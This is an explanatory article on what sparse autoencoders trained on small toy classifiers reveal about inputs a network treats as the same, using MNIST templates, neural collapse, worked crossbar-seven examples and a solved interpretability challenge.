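# Sparse autoencoders on small toy models: what their features show about inputs a network treats as the same

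## What a sparse autoencoder measures, and three ways inputs can share one feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of another network to break those numbers into parts that a person can name. It rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. A single learned direction is often active for inputs that look different, such as a handwritten 7 with a bar through its stem and a 7 without one. An SAE on its own cannot show that the network treats both inputs as the same thing, or what rule the network has learned. The reason is easy to see in a small network.

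### Activations, and neurons that respond to unrelated things

Suppose we train a classifier to recognize handwritten digits using MNIST, a widely used collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image enters as 784 brightness values. Each neuron in a hidden layer of, say, 64 neurons computes a weighted sum of these values using learned weights, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The resulting 64 numbers are the layer's activation for the image, written h, which is a point in 64-dimensional space. The output layer uses only h to compute ten scores, one per digit, as Uh + u, where U is a table of output weights and u is a list of offsets. The classifier picks the digit with the highest score.

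We often can't learn what h contains by looking at which images make each neuron large, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests, Korean text and English dialogue. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

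One explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network itself represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into a narrower layer, h = Mx, and then recover it as ReLU(Mᵀh + m). In their synthetic data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so they knew exactly what there was to represent. Column i of M showed the direction in which the network stored feature i. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other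 three. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the two corners further away. The pentagon works because the ReLU removes the negative readings and a negative offset m can cancel the 0.31 readings. Problems arise only when several features occur together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

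A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can at best predict A's token with certainty and, in the other contexts, give the remaining three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

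### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If features are overlapping directions and only a few are present at a time, one can try to recover them by asking for a description of h that uses few directions. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

where b is a learned vector that acts as a centre for the activations, W has one row per unit of the SAE, and c holds one offset per unit. These units are the latents. (Many papers call them features, which blurs the difference between a unit of the SAE and something the network represents.) There are usually far more latents than dimensions, perhaps 512 for a layer of 64 neurons, and most of them are zero on any one image. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

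ĥ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. All the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by λ. Ideally, the penalty would use the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0, but that count is flat almost everywhere and so gives training no useful gradient. Barez and colleagues explain that the columns of D normally have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could shrink every latent, lengthen every column to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

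The sum of sizes is an imperfect stand-in for the count because penalizing it also shrinks the latents. Suppose h − b has length 10 and lies along one decoder direction. If that latent has value z, the loss is ½(10 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 10 − λ, so the latent is too small by λ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with the TopK version. Its encoder, z = TopK(W(h − b)), keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, and its loss is the squared error alone. The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which tried it on MNIST images. Gao and colleagues scaled it to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

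Neither version of the loss contains the image, its label or the output weights U. Replacing U with random numbers would ruin the classifier but leave the SAE trained on h unchanged. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) worry that an SAE may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They instead train the SAE to keep the network's output distribution the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

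### How researchers interpret a latent

Researchers usually start by listing the inputs on which a latent is largest. If they are all sevens, the latent gets the label "seven". Such a list shows only the top of the latent's range. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in their one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 98% of the text where this latent was strongly active, but only 25% where it was barely on. A label can also fit every example on the list and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well on a common automatic test, although the unit does not respond to most uses of the word.

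Interpreting a latent also means finding out how it affects the output. In the digit classifier the scores are linear in h, so a latent with value z and decoder direction d contributes exactly z·Ud to the ten scores, and the vector Ud shows which digits it favours. With more layers in between, this product is only an approximation or has no direct meaning, so researchers turn to ablation. They remove the latent's contribution from the activation, run the rest of the network and see what changes. Bricken and colleagues used both methods on the Arabic latent. Its direction raised the scores of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse. They explain that these checks were necessary because a latent could reflect a pattern in the training data that has no bearing on the network's function.

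### Three kinds of merging and the tests for them

Suppose one latent is active on both variants of the 7, with and without the crossbar. That observation is compatible with three different situations.

When the network itself merges the variants, they produce nearly the same activation at the layer being studied. The information about the crossbar is gone by then, and an SAE given the same vector twice returns the same latents. A well-studied example is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented in image classifiers. Late in training, the last-layer activations of all training images with the same label cluster closely around their mean. This is measured by Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, which falls as training proceeds. Here Σ_W describes the scatter within classes, Σ_B describes the scatter between the class means, † denotes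 a generalised inverse, and C is the number of classes.

When merging happens at the readout, the two variants have different activations, but the later weights give them the same result. If the activations differ by a vector v, their scores differ by Uv, so the classifier scores them the same exactly when Uv = 0. Because U maps 64 numbers to ten, an activation can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any score.

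Merging in the dictionary is a property of the SAE and doesn't show that the network treats the variants as the same. The SAE uses one latent for both variants, even though their activations differ and the network's later weights may well respond to the difference.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) show in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* how easily merging at the readout can be mistaken for merging in the network. They did not use an SAE. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after joining the classes in pairs, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, and cats with ships. By the usual measure, the last layer's activations collapsed into five clusters, as theory predicts. But within each cluster, images of the same original class still lay closer together. They split each cluster in two with an algorithm that used no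 labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. It correctly identified the original classes of over 93% of the test images, about as many as when the same network is trained on all ten labels. The finer structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

Separating the three situations takes several measurements. The simplest is the distance between the average activations of the two variants, compared with the scatter among images of a single variant and with the distance between different digits. A small distance is not conclusive, because a difference can be small in the activations and still matter to the computation. *Representation biases* (2025) reports networks in which an easy feature carried ten times as much of the variance as a harder one with a similar role in the computation.

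A linear probe is more sensitive. It is a linear classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information, here whether the 7 has a crossbar. If the probe succeeds on new images, the network has not merged the variants, though it may not use the information that distinguishes them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the components of the language model Llama-3.2-1B that feed a probe with those that feed the model's answer. Ablating the components that fed only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions for any of four concepts, while ablating those that fed only the answer changed all of them and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

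To test whether the network uses the difference between two variants, one can multiply that difference by the output weights or intervene on h. The ablation h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ removes the component of h along a unit vector ŵ. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this formula and argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity. The same information may also be present elsewhere in h, where the rest of the network can still use it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence unless a newly trained probe also fails to recover the information after the ablation. For variants, swapping a component is often more informative than removing it. For example, one can replace the plain 7's crossbar component with that of the crossed 7 and check whether the scores change.

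The SAE needs its own test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction ĥ contains less information than the original activation h. If a probe finds the crossbar in h but not in ĥ, the loss occurred in the dictionary.

| | Distance between variants | Probe on h | Probe on ĥ | Swapping the variant component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in the network | near zero | fails | fails | nothing to swap |
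| Merging at the readout | can be large | succeeds | either | scores stay the same |
| Merging in the dictionary | can be large | succeeds | fails | scores may change |

Merging at the readout and merging in the dictionary can occur together, which is why one row does not exclude the other.

### A seven with and without a crossbar

An invented example illustrates the difference. Let the activation be μ + δ for every 7 with a crossbar and μ − δ for every 7 without one, where μ represents what the sevens have in common and δ represents the crossbar. The vectors μ and δ are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 1, so by Pythagoras each activation has squared length 100 + 1 = 101. To keep the algebra short, set b = 0.

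An SAE with one latent for sevens, pointing along μ, gives that latent the value 10 on both variants. The reconstruction is μ each time, and the error has squared length 1. The latent captures 100/101 of the squared length, about 99%, but the reconstruction omits the crossbar. (If δ leaned slightly towards μ, the latent would be slightly stronger on one variant, but a record of only whether it was active would not show this.) Suppose the SAE instead has two latents, one pointing along μ + δ and the other along μ − δ. Each variant activates only its own latent, at √101 ≈ 10.05, and the reconstruction is perfect. The two decoder directions have a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98, so they would look like duplicates on a casual inspection.

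A third dictionary has one latent for μ, one for δ and one for −δ. A person might describe the inputs in the same way, as a seven plus or minus a bar. The full loss, including the penalty, determines how the three dictionaries rank.

| Decoder directions | Active per input | Squared length captured, ignoring shrinkage | Loss | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 1 | 100/101 | ½ + 10λ − ½λ² | 1.495 |
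| μ + δ and μ − δ | 1 | all | √101·λ − ½λ² | 1.000 |
| μ, δ and −δ | 2 | all | 11λ − λ² (for λ below 1) | 1.090 |

Two separate latents give a lower loss than one shared latent by about ½ − 0.05λ, which is positive for every λ below 10, the value at which the shared latent would switch off altogether. Separate latents are therefore always better if a second one is available. In practice, the number of latents is limited. A second latent for sevens lowers the loss by about ½ on each 7, but if it would lower the total loss more elsewhere in the data, the sevens end up with one shared latent. Whether this happens depends on the size of the dictionary, how common the variants are and how far apart they lie, not on what the classifier does with the crossbar. The same trade-off explains why a latent tends to break into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, an effect called feature splitting. The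 third dictionary has a higher loss than the second because a general latent and a specific one both add to the penalty. This also helps explain feature absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

These results do not depend on U. If Uδ = 0, the classifier scores both variants identically, but the SAE still does better with two separate latents. If δ decides between two answers, the SAE with one latent still captures 99%. Whether two variants share a latent therefore doesn't show whether the difference between them affects the output. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case of separate latents, in which an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, but would reveal no structure.

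The effect behind the 99% also occurs in language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance of the activations. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. With squared length in place of variance, the crossbar example has w = 100/101 and a factor of 101, so an overall error of 1/101 means that the SAE loses the crossbar completely.

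### Why small models

We can tell what each dictionary gets right in the crossbar example because μ and δ are given. Nobody has that knowledge for a large language model, but an experimenter can get it for a small model in one of two ways. The first is to plant the features, as Elhage and colleagues did, and score the SAE against this ground truth. The second is to choose the labelling rule, which assigns the training labels, and check on every possible input, or nearly every one, whether the network has learned that rule or another that gives the same answers on the training data.

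Planted features have exposed errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture generated artificial activations from twice as many directions as dimensions. Their SAE recovered the true directions over a fairly wide range of penalties, but when the penalty was too small, it learned the wrong directions despite low reconstruction error. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 planted features in eight dimensions. For two of the 22 features, even a good SAE had a latent whose decoder direction closely matched the feature but which never fired when the feature was present. This happened for 17 features in a badly trained SAE.

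Results from toy models may not apply to real networks, however. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from theirs. Direct evidence is also limited, because few researchers have trained SAEs on tiny classifiers to find out which inputs the classifier treats as the same. Much of the relevant evidence comes from small image autoencoders, planted features and networks that researchers analysed by other means.

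## Handwritten digits: several templates for each digit

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic is one of the few groups to have trained SAEs on tiny classifiers. It described the attempt in a short research note in *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team tried MNIST classifiers before language models because it expected them to be easier, but they turned out to be harder, and it moved on without a full account of how they work. It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and it described the SAE latents in words, without counts or error figures.

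### What Anthropic found in small classifiers

The team trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. It then used several dictionary learning algorithms, a family that includes SAEs, on the networks' activations and tried many settings. The resulting latents were often easy to interpret and specific to a single digit. Often several latents shared a digit, each for a slightly different way of drawing it. Their effects on the output matched their digits. For example, multiplying a decoder direction by the output weights showed that a latent for zeros raised the probability of "0".

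The team had also considered that latents might stand for parts of digits, such as edges, lines or loops at particular positions. Researchers expect parts like these in the early layers of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. No such latents appeared in the MNIST dictionaries.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the networks match images against templates. A classifier without a hidden layer computes each digit's score as one weighted sum of the pixels, so a single template has to serve for every way of writing the digit. A hidden layer makes room for more. If t₁ is a template for a plain 7 and t₂ one for a 7 with a crossbar, the network could compute the score for 7 as

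s₇(x) = a·ReLU(t₁·x − θ) + a·ReLU(t₂·x − θ)

where x is the image, θ is how well the image must match before a template counts, and a is the weight that the output layer gives to each match. A plain 7 switches on the first term and a crossed 7 the second, and either one raises the score.

The templates can share neurons. An image shows one digit drawn in one way, so at most one template should fit it well. If each digit had five equally common templates, each of the fifty would be active on only 2% of images and would rarely be active at the same time as another. A layer can store many features in superposition with little interference when they are active this rarely and seldom overlap.

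On this reading, the variants merge at the readout, at least in the sense that both are classified as 7. Their ten scores can still differ. For example, a plain 7 might slightly raise the score for 1, while a crossed 7 does not. Anthropic's check shows which digit a latent favours, so it supports only the claim that the variants lead to the same answer. The team did not report probing for the variants or swapping one variant's component for the other's, which would test the reading more directly.

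### Templates, or clusters of similar images

The team saw no clear sign that the latents were features of the network "rather than just being clusters of similar data points". It had hoped to find an elbow, a point at which the reconstruction error stops falling steeply as the dictionary grows or as more latents become active. If a layer stored exactly fifty templates and nothing else, fifty latents would reconstruct every activation and a fifty-first would add nothing. But no elbow appeared. To reach a low error, the team needed either about as many latents as there were images in the dataset, which comes close to memorizing the data, or so many active latents on each image that the description was no longer sparse.

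The elbow may be missing because handwriting varies continuously. A 1 can lean at any angle, so there may be no definite number of ways to draw it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines the general problem. In its simplest test, SAEs learned to reconstruct points on a circle, which vary only in angle. The SAEs could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

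A calculation shows what this does to the error. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and only the best-fitting latent is active for each point. The average squared error is then

½ − (N/4π)·sin(2π/N)

which is about 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.050 for 8, 0.013 for 16 and 0.003 for 32. Once there are more than a few latents, each doubling divides the error by about four. The curve never bends sharply, and nothing about it favours one number of latents over another. The missing elbow is therefore compatible with a network that represents slant perfectly well. It does count against a fixed list of separate templates.

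Clusters would also produce the matching effects on the output that Anthropic considered the best evidence that the latents were real. In any group of sevens that the classifier labels correctly, even one chosen at random, 7 has the highest of the ten scores on every image. The scores are linear in the last layer's activation, so the scores at the group's average activation are the averages of the individual scores, and 7 is again the highest. A decoder direction that points from the centre of the data towards this average will therefore normally raise the score for 7. Checking a latent's effect on the output can't distinguish a template from an average of similar images, though it can expose a latent that has nothing to do with the classifier's answer.

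Digit prototypes can also appear without a classifier. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) trained a single layer of ReLU units without labels or a decoder. The loss was lower when at least one unit fitted each input well, and two penalties kept units from becoming constant or redundant. The units became prototypes of digits, which Oursland interprets as the components of a mixture, each covering one region of the data. A linear classifier trained on their outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, against 90.3% for a standard SAE. Since the data alone can produce prototypes, finding them in a classifier's activations is weak evidence about what the classifier has learned to do.

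Some small networks do show the levelling off that Anthropic was looking for. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count latents in a way that gives less weight to those that are rarely or weakly active. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

so ten equally used latents give F = 10. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks of four bits each, where the network has to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. The SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents. With a penalty weight of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept growing, and with a weight of 10 the latents were suppressed altogether. Even here, then, the plateau depends on a setting of the SAE. For their MNIST classifiers, Bereska and colleagues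 used a single dictionary size, four times the width of the layer, so their results don't show whether the count would level off for digits.

### Whether two sevens share a latent depends on the dictionary

Feature splitting makes the number of latents per digit still harder to interpret. The standard example comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Such a split may reflect a distinction the network makes, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that it may also just lower the SAE's loss without recovering another feature.

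Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested on language models whether a large enough SAE would find one correct list of features, as many researchers had hoped. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their evidence comes from eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

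To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, an operation they call stitching. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the closest decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.7, adding the latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, so it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually increased the error because the combined SAE counted the same information twice, so they exchanged whole groups of matching latents instead. By adding and exchanging latents, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The error fell on average at each step, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

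To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combined latents. In their illustration, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active on each input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one per combination, with only one active. The larger SAE's solution is sparser, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

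The same could happen with digits. As the dictionary grows, the shared latent in the crossbar example might split into separate latents for plain and crossed sevens, and later a latent might appear just for crossed sevens that lean right. This could happen even if the classifier stores shape, crossbar and slant along three separate directions. A report that two kinds of 7 share a latent therefore means little unless it also gives the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend trying several to see which suits the task.

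More recent work suggests that larger dictionaries don't simply become finer. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) at all five larger sizes. Some general latents disappeared at medium sizes and came back at the largest. They no longer disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per input as the largest ones. Some splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active latents rather than from the size of the dictionary.

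Their theory also covers a general feature that always occurs with exactly one of two specific features, as a 7 is written either with or without a bar. It implies that a large enough SAE with a suitable number of active latents will have one latent for the general feature and one for each specific feature. If that held for digits, the two kinds of 7 would share a latent, and each would also have its own. But the theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, which may not suit a continuous property such as slant, and the evidence comes from text models.

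### Neural collapse: when one latent per digit is enough

Long training can remove the differences between a digit's templates in the last hidden layer through neural collapse, in which each class's activations gather around their mean. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of deep image classifier on seven datasets, including MNIST. They continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, making 350 passes through the data for MNIST.

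The class means, measured from their common centre, also came to have equal lengths and equal angles between every pair. The cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so for ten digits it is −1/9, which gives an angle of about 96°. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's mean, and the network's decision became equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

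If a digit classifier collapsed completely, its last layer would map all images of the same digit to the same vector. An SAE trained on that layer could then reconstruct all ten vectors with ten latents, using one active latent per image. The error curve would have an elbow at ten latents, where the error reached zero. The latent for 7 would raise the score for 7 and lower each of the other nine scores by one ninth as much. A plain 7 and a crossed 7 would share this latent in a dictionary of any size, because the network would give them the same vector.

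Anthropic saw several latents per digit and no elbow, so the layers it studied can't have collapsed completely. That doesn't contradict Papyan and his colleagues, whose result concerns the last layer of much deeper networks after long training. Simpler networks don't always collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured collapse in fully connected networks of many widths and depths after 80 passes through SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. In most of them, the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between class means stayed above 1, whereas complete collapse would bring it to 0.

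The choice of images given to the SAE also matters. For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports collapse on the training images but not on the test images. An SAE given new digits may therefore find differences between variants of a digit that have almost vanished from the network's activations on the training images.

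An SAE with latents to spare can separate variants of a digit even when a layer has nearly collapsed them together. In the crossbar example, the gain from giving each 7 its own latent shrinks with the square of the crossbar's length but never reaches zero. The CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on paired classes kept small differences of this kind within each pair. Their activations first formed ten groups, one for each original class, and only later drew together into the five groups that the labels required. SAEs trained on activations from two points in the same network's training could therefore find different numbers of latents per label.

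Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, closer in size to Anthropic's, still keeps clusters with the same label separable in that layer after training by gradient descent. The data came from several Gaussian clusters, some of which shared a label. If the ways of writing a 7 form clusters like these, we should expect a small classifier to keep them apart in its hidden layer and merge them at the readout. With further training, collapse can merge them before the readout, and the classifier's answers need not change.

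### Strokes or whole digits

Anthropic's dictionaries contained whole digits and no strokes, but this may be due more to the SAEs than to the classifiers. The evidence comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which compared five kinds of SAE on MNIST. This experiment used no classifier. The SAEs reconstructed the pixels of the images, and only separate tests on large vision models used network activations. The MNIST results therefore show how each SAE describes the same images, not what a network has learned about them.

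Four of the SAEs had ordinary encoders, which compute all latents in one step. The fifth, MP-SAE, uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit and chooses its latents one at a time:

1. Subtract the centre b from the image x to get the remainder r.
2. Find the decoder direction d with the largest product d·r.
3. Give that latent the value d·r and subtract (d·r)d from the remainder.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new remainder.

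A sequential encoder chooses each latent based on what the earlier ones have not yet reconstructed. After choosing a latent for a whole 7, for example, it can choose one for the crossbar. A one-step encoder will give two nearly identical latents for sevens high values on the same image, although the second adds almost nothing to the reconstruction.

With 1,000 latents and about ten active per image, the SAE with a plain ReLU encoder learned latents that looked like whole digits. The other three one-step SAEs, including TopK, learned pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both. Its most frequently active latents were strokes, while those with the highest average values looked like idealized digits. It tended to select the digits first and then refine them with strokes. When the researchers enlarged the dictionary but kept ten latents active, MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving, while those of the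 other four levelled off.

One of their images shows a zero with a stroke inside it, similar to the crossed 7. MP-SAE recovered the zero and its stroke with only two latents. The ReLU SAE left out the stroke and reconstructed an ordinary zero, probably because its dictionary consisted mostly of whole digits. The stroke is present in the pixels and no network is involved, so the merging happened in the dictionary.

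Whether we see templates or parts can therefore depend on the type of encoder. Anthropic tried several algorithms, so its result is less likely to be an artifact of one of them, but it did not say which ones it tried.

Another way around the problem is to do without an SAE and read the features from the classifier's weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this possible by changing the network. Their MNIST classifier first applies a linear map to the image. A bilinear layer then computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them together, where an ordinary layer would compute one sum and apply ReLU. If x now stands for the mapped image, the score of each digit is a sum of products of pairs of entries of x, which one can write as xᵀQx with a symmetric table of weights Q for that digit. Linear algebra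 then gives an exact decomposition:

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

The vectors vᵢ, called eigenvectors, are at right angles to one another. Each represents a pattern in the image, and the number λᵢ gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect on the digit's score. The decomposition is exact and requires no images to compute.

Only a few of the 512 values of λᵢ for the digit 5 were far from zero. The two strongest patterns in favour of a 5 responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. Patterns against a 5 included an upward curve at the top right. For other digits, some patterns looked like the whole digit. The strongest patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the size of the network. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.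 The patterns were this clear only when the researchers added noise to the training images. Without noise, the networks also relied on stray pixels near the edges.

| | What the method describes | What it finds | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | activations of classifiers with 16 to 64 neurons per layer | whole digits, several for each | low error only with about as many latents as images, or with many active |
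| Costa and colleagues, ReLU SAE | pixels | whole digits | 1,000 latents |
| Costa and colleagues, MP-SAE | pixels | whole digits, then strokes | 1,000 latents, 10 active |
| Pearce and colleagues | weights of a bilinear classifier | strokes and some whole digits | cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs; 0.01% accuracy lost with a handful of patterns |

The two patterns for the top of the 5 show merging at the readout without an SAE. Fives with a higher or lower top stroke activate different patterns, and both patterns add to the same score. But even an exact decomposition doesn't settle whether the network uses templates or parts. Suppose a bilinear network has two templates for a 7, p and q, each of length 1 and with cosine c between them, and computes the score (p·x)² + (q·x)². Since p and q are not at right angles, the eigenvectors point instead along p + q, which is what the two sevens have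 in common, and p − q, which is the crossbar. Their λ values are 1 + c and 1 − c, or 1.98 and 0.02 if c = 0.98. Someone who decomposed the weights would find a general 7 and a very faint crossbar, even though we built the network from two templates. Both descriptions give each seven the same score, 1 + c².

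## A digit network that puts two opposite kinds of image in one class

In an ordinary MNIST classifier the labels are the digits, so latents for whole digits are unsurprising and reveal little about the rule the network has learned. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, built a harder test case. Casper invented a rule that sorted MNIST images into two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and published the network without the rule, challenging others to recover it by examining the network's internals. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule, and Heimersheim posted the solution under a username in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023). The network put images resembling one particular handwritten 1 in the same class as images resembling the negative of that 1, and put everything in between in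 the other class.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn analysed the network mainly with principal components and feature visualisation, and did not use an SAE. This section presents their evidence first, then reasons about what an SAE would find in the network.

### The challenge

Casper thought that mechanistic interpretability researchers too often chose problems their methods could already solve, and so posed two problems that they had not picked themselves. In the second, a small transformer classified pairs of numbers, and the same two researchers explained its mechanism without recovering the classification rule.

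The digit network has two convolutional layers, a layer of 200 neurons, and an output layer that computes one score for each class. Casper gave four hints: there were two labels, the network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly, one sentence could describe the rule, and a certain picture of a 1 might help. In the retrospective *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper regretted giving the picture, because it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model, but was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. According to their companion post on the transformer, each challenge took the two of them about 24 working hours, not counting the later tests.

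### Two arms and a corner

The analysis centred on the 200-neuron layer. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data varies most, and the first two accounted for roughly 90% of the variance in this layer's activations. Plotted along these two directions, the activations formed a V, with nearly every image on one of its two straight arms. Images that the network assigned to class 0 lay around the corner where the arms met, and images in class 1 lay further out on either arm.

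To learn what the arms stood for, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron or direction as strongly as possible. The images for the arms were hard to read. Those for single neurons were clearer, and most of the readable ones showed the shape of a 1 in either positive or negative values. Neurons with the positive shape made up the right arm, and those with the negative shape made up the left. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful.

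All the detectors pushed the output towards class 1 when they fired. This is unusual, since one would expect some neurons for each class. It suggests that the network outputs class 0 by default when neither group fires.

The image from the hint lay furthest out on the right arm. The furthest image on the left arm was a 0, which gave the researchers no useful clue. They then made a negative of the hint image by replacing each brightness value v with 1 − v, and this negative matched the direction of the left arm.

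This is merging at the readout. Only the difference between the two scores decides the class:

D = w·h + k

Here h is the activation, w is the difference between the two rows of output weights, and k is a constant. Let r be the activation at the corner, and let p and q be unit vectors along the right and left arms. An image at distance s along the right arm has activation r + sp, so its D is s(w·p) higher than at the corner. An image at distance t along the left arm has activation r + tq, so its D is t(w·q) higher. If t = s(w·p)/(w·q), both images have the same D, and therefore the same class probabilities, although their activations are far apart.

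### From two detectors to one number

Knowing that the neurons detect a 1 and its negative does not yet give a rule. Write x for an image, c for the hint picture and 1 − c for its negative, and measure similarity by multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products. By trial and error, the researchers found that the labels depended on the difference between the two similarities. This difference is a single weighted sum of the pixels:

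x·c − x·(1 − c) = x·c − x·1 + x·c = 2x·c − x·1 = 2x·(c − ½)

where 1 stands for an image with every pixel at 1, and ½ for a uniformly grey one. Let m = x·(c − ½). The inferred rule assigns class 0 when

−17305 < m < −7762

and class 1 otherwise. About 17,000 of the 60,000 images lie above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The rule agrees with the network's own labels on 96.2% of the images.

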